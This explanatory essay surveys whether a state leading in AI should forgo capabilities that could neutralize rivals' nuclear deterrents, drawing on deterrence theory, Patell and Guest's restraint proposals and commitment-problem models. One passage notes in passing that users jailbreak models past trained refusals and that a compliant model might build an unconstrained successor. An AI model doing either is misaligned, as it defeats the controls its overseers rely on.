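# Forgoing AI capabilities that would neutralize rivals' nuclear deterrents

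## Second-strike forces and the ways AI could neutralize them

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the strongest of them deter one another by threatening devastating retaliation. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could free one side from this threat. A state far ahead in the technology might learn to find and destroy a rival's hidden missiles, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles it launched. If the leading state chose to forgo these capabilities, its rivals would still be able to retaliate. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles.

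### What makes a second strike secure

Deterrence works by persuading an adversary that the penalty for an action will outweigh whatever it hopes to gain. For nuclear deterrence, the means of inflicting that penalty must survive the adversary's own attack. A state has a secure second strike when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, said in a March 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a first strike against such a state would be suicidal.

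Deterrence therefore depends on the force a state would have left after an attack. In the 1950s, many commentators thought a handful of hydrogen bombs was enough to deter one. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be madness. Wohlstetter (1958), then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked through this example in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He assumed that the ten bombers were kept at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater opening beneath them. He estimated that the chance of one of them surviving an attack on that scale was about one in a million. Any bombers already in the air would still have to get past an alert air defense.

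Wohlstetter listed six requirements, all of which a retaliatory force must meet. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate made and communicated, reach enemy territory, penetrate the enemy's defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

This is why the size of an arsenal does not by itself determine whether it deters an attack. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that in January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 620. If China could be sure of landing even a few dozen of its warheads after being attacked, most governments would find that prospect intolerable. There is no technical answer to how many warheads are enough, because, as Winter-Levy says, that depends on what is at stake and who is deciding.

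States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and owning several kinds. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos spread across Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The US Department of Defense argues in *U.S. Nuclear Triad* that this dispersal would force an adversary to mount a large-scale attack. But silos cannot move and an attacker knows where they are, so their owner has a reason to fire the missiles before incoming warheads land.

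Launch on warning is the posture of launching missiles after satellites and radars detect an attack but before anything has exploded. Leaders have to decide within the attacking missiles' flight time, which is less than 30 minutes. The terminology is inconsistent. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that US departments prefer the term "launch under attack" for an option that would also launch missiles before the first detonation.

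Launch on warning risks a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American missiles that did not exist, and nothing followed because the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. A state that begins to doubt its second strike may still turn to launch on warning, as Su and colleagues expect. China may already be doing so. The Pentagon describes Chinese progress toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, though the Arms Control Association observes that China's own account of its forces falls short of confirming this.

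Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. These mobile launchers survive by moving in short bursts, often at night or under cloud, between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting. The United States has none. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not tolerate nuclear weapons on their highways.

Missile submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound, but the ocean distorts sound and modern submarines make very little of it. Submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. Britain's nuclear deterrent relies entirely on them. Even one surviving submarine matters a great deal because each carries many warheads. The Congressional Research Service counts around 1,000 warheads on twelve operational American submarines under New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that expired in February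 2026, or a little over 80 per submarine. Winter-Levy estimates that one submarine could carry as many as 200.

Bombers are the easiest of the four to destroy on the ground. Wohlstetter compared a bomber squadron costing perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, including tankers, with the sixteen-million-dollar missile that might eliminate it. Governments keep bombers partly because they can launch them in a crisis where an adversary will see them, then recall them. The United States combines silos, submarines and bombers in a nuclear triad, so an attacker who achieved a breakthrough against one would still face the other two.

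### Why a far stronger state still has to hold back

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In Winter-Levy's summary, theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis held that once both sides have nuclear weapons, contests between them depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take the greater risk.

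Suppose a much stronger state demands territory or a change of regime from a weaker one. The weaker state would lose a war, but it can take steps that make a nuclear exchange more likely, by design or by accident, and the stronger state would lose cities in that exchange. Because only the weaker state's survival is at stake, it can credibly run more risk, so the stronger state has to limit its demands to something short of the other's core interests. Winter-Levy's examples are Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, and North Korea, whose economy is a thousandth the size of the American and South Korean economies combined. Washington has limited leverage over either on the matters they care about most. Where core interests are not at stake, stronger states still have plenty of room for sanctions, pressure and even war.

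Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, object that this reasoning is circular. Schelling's models assume that each side can inflict unacceptable damage, so resolve decides the outcome in them. If one side could destroy most or all of the other's weapons, capability would matter again. Lieber and Press think many pairs of nuclear states already fit this description. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much more confident that second strikes will survive, but they agree that a state whose AI did undermine nuclear deterrence could threaten and dominate its adversaries without a rival. Writers on AI call such a position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will without fear of unacceptable retaliation.

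### Three routes to neutralizing a deterrent

Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways a state could eliminate a rival's second-strike capability: destroying its arsenal, disabling its command and communications, or intercepting what it launches. These correspond to Wohlstetter's hurdles of surviving an attack, passing on the order to retaliate, and getting past defenses. Experts dispute whether AI could make any of these methods possible.

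**Destroying the arsenal.** Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. An attack that left the opponent unable to retaliate would be what strategists call a "splendid first strike". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that such a strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours. By the mid-1960s, Lieber and Press write, neither superpower could hope to carry one out, because there were too many targets on too many kinds of launcher and missiles were too inaccurate.

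An attacker needs accuracy to destroy silos, but it has to find missile trucks and submarines before it can destroy them. Submarine tracking therefore belongs on this route, even though following a submarine does not harm it. AI might shrink the area where a mobile launcher could be by reading satellite images and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. In most public models, the attacker blankets that whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area would use up less of its limited supply. At sea, software might combine faint traces from sonar, from instruments that sense a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and from satellite radar that picks up wakes. The attack need not be nuclear. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, raises the possibility that ubiquitous sensors, AI and conventional precision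 weapons could together put mobile nuclear forces at risk.

**Disabling command and communications.** An attacker could prevent retaliation by stopping the rival's government from ordering a launch. The US system that warns of an attack and carries the launch order has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centers. An attacker could bomb some of these, which is why *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) includes command, control and communications facilities among counterforce targets. AI would most likely contribute by helping cyber operations get inside the rival's networks, blind its early warning or delay its orders. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might mainly give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

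**Intercepting launched missiles.** Missile defense has to detect a launch, track warheads traveling at about twenty times the speed of sound, and hit them, in under half an hour. Attackers add decoys, which cost less than the interceptors used against them. AI might distinguish real warheads from decoys, predict trajectories better, or help design lighter and more agile interceptors.

The routes reinforce one another. A missile defense that would fail against a rival's full salvo might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so a rival can see it as a threat even if its owner considers it purely defensive. Lieber and Press describe American missile defense, antisubmarine warfare, surveillance, offensive cyber operations and precision strike as parts of a single effort to neutralize adversaries' strategic forces. A state that gave up only one of these capabilities would reassure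 its rivals less than it might expect.

### What a leader could give up

A leading state could stop before researching a capability, building it, fielding it, or using it. Where it stops matters a great deal, for example in a program to detect missile submarines.

Research establishes whether a capability can work, and the US Navy has already done some. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project aimed to collect oceanographic data and train software to outperform people at tracking tasks, using reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward. Russia and China would find it hard to distinguish such work from ordinary ocean science, and ending it would change little that a satellite could photograph. But a state that did forgo the research would take the longest to develop the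 capability if it later changed course, because it would not know which sensors to buy or what signal to look for.

Building means turning the research findings into underwater drones, trained software and large numbers of sensors. Factories are easier to spot than laboratories, though much of the hardware could pass for survey equipment. A state that had stopped after the research might need several years of manufacturing to catch up.

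In the fielding stage, a state lays the sensors in the water, for instance across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, a chokepoint that Horowitz mentions. A rival is most likely to notice at this stage, because ships have to lay the network and some of it may have to go near the rival's coast. But if the finished equipment is already in a warehouse, its owner might lay it within months. The rival would then have to worry about breakout, which means abandoning a limit quickly enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond.

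Use means attacking the submarines that the network has found. A state that gave up only use would keep the full ability to attack and could reverse its decision with one order. Its rival would see sensors on the seabed and have only a promise that the state would not attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" in roughly this sense: the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had AI systems that made doing so easy. Forgoing means not acquiring the ability at all, which is a stronger step.

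Software changes this sequence. If the advance is a program that analyzes data the navy already collects, a government could build and field it on its own computers, without expanding factories or sending out ships. Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not know such a breakthrough had occurred, whereas they could see and counter sensors spread across an ocean or a large missile defense.

### Whether to refrain, and whether anyone would believe it

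Advocates of restraint argue that a rival who expects to lose its deterrent may attack while it still can, and that avoiding such a war is worth more to the leading state than the power to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to meet any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Opponents of restraint argue that deterrence might fail anyway. They favor damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country through counterforce strikes, defenses or both. In their view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a president who had given up the means of saving the other eighteen would have betrayed the people living in them.

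A rival may doubt a leading state's promise to forgo these capabilities, because the promise would have to hold after the leader had become far more powerful and possibly changed governments. Patell and Guest concede that a penalty large enough to bind a state today may look trivial compared with what it could gain by breaking its promise later. They reply that a rival unsure of the leader's abilities and intentions may not need complete reassurance, only enough to make attacking first seem the worse option.

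## The case that restraint serves the leading state and can be made believable

The case for restraint starts with the leading state's own safety. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent in five years still has it now, and most of what it could do in that time would endanger the leading state. It could go to war, keep its missiles closer to launch, or automate more of its launch decisions.

### What a frightened rival might do

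The weaker state fears what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which a country with a decisive strategic advantage uses it to end other countries' sovereignty. A government that saw this coming might accept a risk of nuclear escalation that it otherwise never would. Patell and Guest argue that the resulting war would do the United States enormous harm even if it had a good chance of winning. They therefore reject the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries.

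Analysts disagree about how likely such a war is. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage rivals' AI projects, for example by interfering with training runs or attacking data centers, and they propose a deterrence regime based on that threat. Patell and Guest consider their view the most pessimistic and that of Burdette and colleagues at RAND the most optimistic.

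In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects that AI matching people across most kinds of work will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense. Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they think a rival is about to neutralize their deterrent, even if the capability they fear is a technical fantasy.

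If Fearon is right, the leading state would lose little through restraint, because it would be giving up an ability it was never going to have, and it might still calm a nervous rival. But restraint would be hard to demonstrate, because the rival would fear secret work.

Mueller lists three ways to head off a preventive attack: make it look futile, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the would-be attacker. The threat of retaliation is weak against sabotage or a cyberattack if nobody can prove who did it, which is one reason to take reassurance seriously.

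A rival could also respond without going to war by changing how it handles its own weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear danger depends fundamentally on how secure states think their retaliatory forces are. A government that trusts its second strike has little need for an algorithm that detects launches faster, and it would have to accept the algorithm's faults. Since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, programmers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones. An adversary might hack it or feed it false signals, and operators who trusted it too much might not question an alarm the way Petrov did in 1983.

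A government that fears a disarming strike has more reason to accept those faults. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter for this situation, although accounts differ on whether it was ever fully deployed. By most descriptions, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Horowitz thinks that states which see themselves as highly vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted by automation than others. They may also be the least willing to sign an agreement that keeps a human in control of every launch. The speed of AI-enabled conventional war adds to the pressure, because a government that fears losing before it has time to think may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to fire.

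Horowitz admits that the evidence for this is thin, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. He mainly contrasts the United States, which has promised to keep a human in the loop, with Russia, which has pursued a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon. But Russia has thousands of warheads and a large submarine fleet, so doubts about its second strike are not the obvious explanation for Poseidon, and Horowitz himself points to the weakness of its conventional forces. He adds that armed forces dislike weapons they cannot control, and that uncrewed submarines able to stay at sea for years might make a small nuclear power's retaliation more reliable. The case for restraint needs only a modest version of his claim, though, because if a frightened rival's warning system malfunctions, any missiles it launches by mistake would land on the state that frightened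 it.

### Why a strong state might choose to stay vulnerable

Strategists made similar arguments long before AI became a concern. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis studied situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in response and everyone ends up worse off. The dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones.

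Nobody can protect a city from nuclear weapons, but the prospect of retaliation makes attacking one as senseless as attacking an impregnable fortress. Missile submarines suited Jervis's argument especially well. They protected their owner by threatening cities, and their missiles were then too inaccurate to endanger the other side's silos, so both rivals could be safe at once. If one rival learns to sink the other's submarines or shoot down their missiles, only that rival is safe, and the other will respond.

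Charles Glaser, another theorist of nuclear strategy, argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that a state that wants only security can show it by limiting the forces that threaten its rival's deterrent, because an expansionist state would find the same limits much harder to accept. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), which he wrote with Steve Fetter, applies similar reasoning to China and concludes that Washington should forgo the ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. Glaser and Fetter thought the benefits of this ability were small. They expected that pursuing it would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis and persuade Beijing that American motives were hostile. They also thought China could do a good deal to defeat the effort by improving its own forces.

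AI could weaken that last argument. If a breakthrough in submarine tracking came quickly and China could not counter it, the effort would no longer be futile, and the case for forgoing it would have to rest on the danger of escalation and the message the effort would send.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues more broadly that a dominant state gains by limiting its own freedom of action. The winner of a great war can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build an order they will accept. To build one, it has to limit itself through treaties, alliances and shared institutions in which weaker states have a say. Because its lead will shrink, it benefits from trading some of its freedom while it is strong for rules that will still favor it when it is weaker. The weaker states accept because they fear being dominated or abandoned.

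Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and finds that self-binding was most extensive after 1945, with NATO and the postwar economic institutions. He credits this partly to the size of the American lead and partly to democracy. Foreign governments could watch the public debate over American policy and lobby to change it, so they had more reason to trust it.

Randall Schweller, a realist, reviewed the book in *International Security* in 2001. He doubted that institutions can restrain the state that dominates them and thought the Soviet threat explained much of what Ikenberry credits to institutions. Ikenberry's book already contains an answer. If fear of the Soviet Union had held the Western order together, the order should have broken down after 1991, yet NATO survived and took in new members.

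That reply is good on the allies' behavior but weaker on whether institutions restrained the United States. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and over the objections of France and Germany.

Another gap in the analogy with AI is that Ikenberry's winners mostly bound themselves to friends and to enemies they had already beaten, and a nuclear rival is neither. His closest case is German reunification in 1990, when the Soviet Union let a united Germany join NATO. Ikenberry argues that Moscow found this easier to accept because Western institutions constrained Germany. But Soviet leaders also had thousands of nuclear warheads to fall back on, and a rival facing an AI that could disarm it would fear losing that protection.

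### What Patell and Guest mean by restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a comparable promise to adversaries. Restraint in their sense leaves the power to trample others in place and depends on a commitment not to use it. (CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, from a Washington think tank, makes a case for "restraint" in a different sense, meaning fewer military commitments abroad.)

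Patell and Guest also describe a stronger step, the foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The United States might forgo dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, by building AI systems that lack them. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when the government asks.

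Such a guarantee would leave a rival with nothing to fear from American AI if the rival could be sure of it, but Patell and Guest explain why it could not. Dangerous abilities tend to arrive along with general ones, so developers would have to find and remove them. An AI that helps with ordinary science might still lead to a weapon that needs no AI to work. Users have often coaxed models into doing things their developers trained them to refuse, and a model that obeyed the rules might help build a successor that did not. The rival would also have to believe that no other powerful systems were hidden in a secret data center. A method for making AI behavior permanent across generations would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled it could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

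If the United States cannot guarantee its restraint, it could still arrange to face a penalty for breaking its promise. An aggressive government that hopes to dominate its rivals later has good reason to avoid a war now, so it would gladly spend large sums to look peaceful. A rival therefore learns little from sacrifices that the United States makes whether or not it later keeps its promise. In Glaser's case, an aggressive state loses its chance when it accepts limits, but a state expecting an overwhelming advantage from AI may only have to wait. A penalty that applies only to betrayal can make the government prefer to keep its promise when the time comes, provided the penalty outweighs what it would gain by breaking it. Formal models in Patell and Guest's appendices show how hard that condition is to meet.

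They are optimistic because they doubt that rivals will be certain of the worst. An adversary may not be convinced that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample the adversary's interests. The adversary may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until then. But a government with these doubts is less likely to attack even without a promise, a limit to the argument that they do not dwell on. Restraint would therefore matter most to a government that was seriously worried and had not yet made up its mind.

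The promise would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Measures a government could adopt now

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Over years of meetings, American officials could explain what they wanted AI for and point to uses that would help both sides, such as eradicating diseases. They would also learn whether their reassurances were working. Patell and Guest concede that private assurances are weak evidence of intent, since a government with bad intentions would offer the same ones. A rival might also hide its doubts until it attacked. They see diplomacy as a way to negotiate commitments that require more sacrifice.

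The government could also write its promise into the rules that AI systems follow. Developers already publish model specifications, documents that set out how they intend a system to behave, and these could require the system to respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States has pledged such respect in the UN Charter, and to China in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Agencies could audit any removal of this requirement, restrict access to models without it, and change the specification only through a public process.

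Patell and Guest make only modest claims for these rules. Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and the procedures add little friction. Heavy spending on research into this problem would also be weak evidence of restraint, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway. Appointing officials with a record of restraint may not reassure foreign governments either, which may not know the record and may wonder whether the officials would stay restrained once they had overwhelming power.

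The most alarming weapons would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most closely guarded projects. The Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting for some of these projects, so that only a few leaders and staff of the defense and intelligence committees in Congress learn of them. Patell and Guest suggest ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They would also have the Pentagon declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression, and include its policy chief, who already helps oversee the programs, in the diplomacy. They concede that the announcement could backfire by telling rivals that such weapons are coming. A rival would also have to believe that members of Congress who learned of a disarming weapon would object to it, when some might welcome it.

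The same doubt applies to war powers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered limited strikes without seeking its approval, including those on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear program in 2025. Patell and Guest would require the president to at least consult Congress before a first strike, so that a president who broke the promise would face opposition at home.

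A law meant to constrain a disarming attack could easily fail to cover it. The proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014 would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A disarming attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A president could also carry out the attack as a covert action. In extraordinary circumstances, the law on covert action lets the White House inform only eight congressional leaders, and the White House can extend that secrecy after 180 days. Congress could tighten these rules, but it did not pass the 2014 bill or two later attempts to reform war powers.

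The deeper problem with measures that rely on political embarrassment is that breaking the promise may have few consequences. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they think the country gained from it. Foreign governments normally respond to a broken promise by withholding cooperation, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the state would still lose something, since a feared hegemon gives up the goodwill it could have had by out-innovating everyone else, but they doubt that this loss would be enough to deter it.

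### Escrow, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Their more speculative measures are meant to penalize a broken agreement with material loss instead of embarrassment. In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds something valuable and keeps or destroys it if the owner breaks an agreement. Money would work badly, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and attack the next day.

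Computer chips are a better candidate for the deposit. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. AI might create so much wealth that today's fortunes look trivial, so Patell and Guest suggest, partly as a thought experiment, pledging prized historical artifacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful. A dominant state might also take its chips back by force, though it would then have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time.

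Another idea, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The United States already locks its nuclear weapons with devices called permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use, such as by a rogue officer, but don't stop the government that holds the codes from firing.

Active shields would reassure a rival only if it could verify the locks, knew that no unlocked replacements existed, and saw that such weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal. Someone would also have to build a weapon that could detect whether an attack had happened, even though its owner would have a motive to fool it into firing and the enemy would have a motive to fool it into staying locked. Patell and Guest think a geographic lock would be easier. A Minuteman III missile that disabled itself on entering a particular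 country's airspace would only need to detect its own location.

Active shields alone would not solve the problem of missile defense. An interceptor already meets Drexler's standard because it fires only at missiles in flight, but a rival may still fear it as part of a first strike. The locks would have to go on the weapons that carry out that strike.

Automatic degradation would work like the active shield in reverse. A first strike by the United States would trigger a mechanism that would damage or lock American assets. A simple version would cut the power to the military's most important data centers. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. That provision brought the sanctions back in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognize the result. The clause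 also applied to a country far weaker than the states that backed it.

In the AI version, the strongest state would have to build the mechanism that penalizes it. An adversary might trigger the mechanism with faked evidence, and a harsher penalty would make Washington demand more certainty before accepting it. The United States might also train new systems outside the mechanism. Patell and Guest say the country is very unlikely to give up so much of its sovereignty today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They offer these ideas for a future in which war looks close enough to justify drastic steps.

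A government could adopt Patell and Guest's mild measures next year, but these would do little to restrain a state that had already achieved dominance. The measures that might restrain it depend on technology and political will that do not exist. The most plausible part of Patell and Guest's case is their hope that several mild measures together would keep an unconvinced rival from attacking.

### Which promise a rival would accept

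Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask how much power the leading state would keep, whereas the promise discussed so far concerns how it would use that power. They worry that AI progress could accelerate itself, turning a small lead into one too large for others to close. They describe two kinds of assurance, which special security hardware on AI chips might help support.

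A sovereignty guarantee is a promise that a state's AI work will not threaten other countries' independence, whatever happens to the overall balance of power. In its nuclear form, the state promises not to develop technology that would undermine others' deterrents. Some of that technology, such as highly advanced missile defense, is easy to foresee, and Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could restrict it even without special chips, as the ABM Treaty once did. Unforeseen technology is much harder to restrict, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system to be sure that nobody was working on, for example, a new way to find submarines. A broader guarantee would also rule out powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others, which would extend protection to countries with no nuclear deterrent.

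A balance of power guarantee is a promise that nobody will get far ahead in AI. States could cap the computing power that goes into training a model, or limit the total in their data centers. They could agree to share leading models, pool all advanced development in a joint international project, or give each bloc the means to switch off much of the other's computing. None of these measures is foolproof. A cap on computing power, for example, does not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms, and the state with more chips could put more AI systems to work on finding them.

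The leading state would much prefer to give the sovereignty guarantee. A rival that believed the promise would lose its reason to attack, and the leader could keep its technology and most of the wealth that came with it. Under a balance of power guarantee, the leader would have to hold back or share the technology that put it ahead.

The lagging state has to think about its bargaining position in ten years. Suppose it signs a treaty that bans seabed sensor networks and space-based interceptors. The leader complies fully while its economy and research move further ahead, and then one of its laboratories develops a submarine-detection method that the treaty does not mention. The lagging state can demand an amendment, but it has much less to offer or threaten than when it signed. Aarne and Petrie expect that lagging states may therefore use the leverage they still have to push for a balance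 of power guarantee early.

The lagging state's deterrent would still protect its core interests for as long as it worked, and Aarne and Petrie allow that the state could use its weapons as leverage later, from a weaker position. Which guarantee it needs depends largely on how confident it is that it would notice the new technology before the technology was ready. If it expected to notice in time, a sovereignty guarantee might be enough, especially if the leader also shared some of its AI. If not, it would have to insist on parity while it still could. Aarne and Petrie call both sovereignty and balance of power guarantees radical and speculative. They think some balance of power measures are technically more feasible, and that the leading state has a strong motive to invent ways of making sovereignty guarantees believable.

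### Reassuring a rival through resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that weapons capable of disarming another nation are a great danger. He expects AI to advance in many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will on the rest. He worries more about an accumulation of smaller harms, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure.

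Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to the sabotage regime of Hendrycks and colleagues. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because there is no clear threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. Under his strategy, the two countries would pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also avoid using its new capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others, invest heavily in intelligence on foreign AI, and keep its own development from falling behind.

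The central element is resilience, which means dispersing and hardening AI facilities, protecting infrastructure, and preparing society to operate through disruption. Mazarr compares this to a secure second-strike capability. He writes that Cold War peace rested on each side's certainty that the other could retaliate, so a country whose AI and economy can survive an attack should likewise have less reason to panic.

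Mazarr grants that there is too little trust between Washington and Beijing for promises alone to solve the problem, and that a sudden breakthrough could change both sides' calculations. Two parts of his plan also conflict, since he wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI but also suggests hiding some AI to protect it from attack.

The pledge is unequal if one side is well ahead. By promising not to touch American data centers, China would protect the American lead and give up what Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a lagging state's main source of leverage. Beijing could reasonably ask for a commitment about its submarines in return.

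RAND's other proposal puts even more weight on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make avoiding strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. They would make the American AI industry harder to cripple and develop counters to adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

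Countermeasures could weaken one cause of preventive war, since a country that can withstand a setback has less need to strike first. They would make the United States calmer, but the state most likely to panic is the one that is behind, and countermeasures could make its panic worse. If they included a much better missile defense, Russia and China would fear for their deterrents, and an American assurance that the defense was only for getting through the transition would not calm them.

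## The case that no promise of restraint would hold

A leading state could sincerely promise restraint and still fail to convince its rivals. A rival deciding whether to attack has to predict what the leader will want once it can dominate, and the leader's current intentions don't settle that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the promiser will gain by breaking it once its power has grown.

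### How a war can start without a lie or a mistake

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to settle without fighting it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. Both countries would do better to divide whatever they are disputing roughly four to one than to fight and divide what is left.

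James Fearon, the skeptic about AI-enabled disarming strikes, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments fight, and gave two main answers. One is that governments hide what they know and have reasons to bluff. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how the two sides' forces compared. It could not explain this without revealing how it planned to win, and the Russians had no reason to take its word, so they kept refusing to compromise with an opponent they expected to beat. If hidden information were the only cause of war, a well-meaning leader in AI would just need a convincing way to show its intentions.

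Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which better information does not solve. Suppose everyone knows that one state will soon be much stronger, and that its rival would have a fair chance of winning a war now. The rising state would gladly promise to keep its later demands modest to avoid that war, but once stronger it will be able to demand more and will have no reason not to. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both governments would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless.

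This argument assumes that neither government wants conquest or misjudges the other. Fearon writes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, and it can fear this without expecting an invasion. China, for example, might dread negotiating over Taiwan without a working deterrent even if it never expected an American attack.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to calm them by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but he thinks nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. Once stronger, Russia would have pushed harder, because Austria would have had to put up with it. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the First World War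 by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can make concessions now, but its rival has little reason to trust its promises of later ones. A state that rises slowly has many years to concede enough to make peace worthwhile for its rival, but one that rises suddenly may be unable to do so even by giving up everything in the meantime.

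For governments that care mainly about the long run, Powell's model gives a simple condition. Call the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning a war Δ, and the share of the stakes that a war would destroy d. The declining state attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, the declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half or more, no shift is big enough to make it attack. That seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers, since a nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what they were fighting over.

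But the condition only applies if a later war would be as destructive as one fought now, and a state that could disarm its rival would escape most of that destruction. Suppose, for illustration, that the stakes are worth 100, and that a war today would destroy 60 and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 40. Fighting now is then worth 20 to the declining state. Later, its rival will have a 95 percent chance of winning. If a later war would still destroy 60, the rival could expect only 38 from fighting, so the declining state could satisfy it by conceding 38 and keep 62, far more than the 20 it could expect from attacking now. But if the rival has learned to disarm it, a later war might destroy only 5. The rival could then expect about 90 from fighting, leaving the declining state only about 10, so attacking now looks better.

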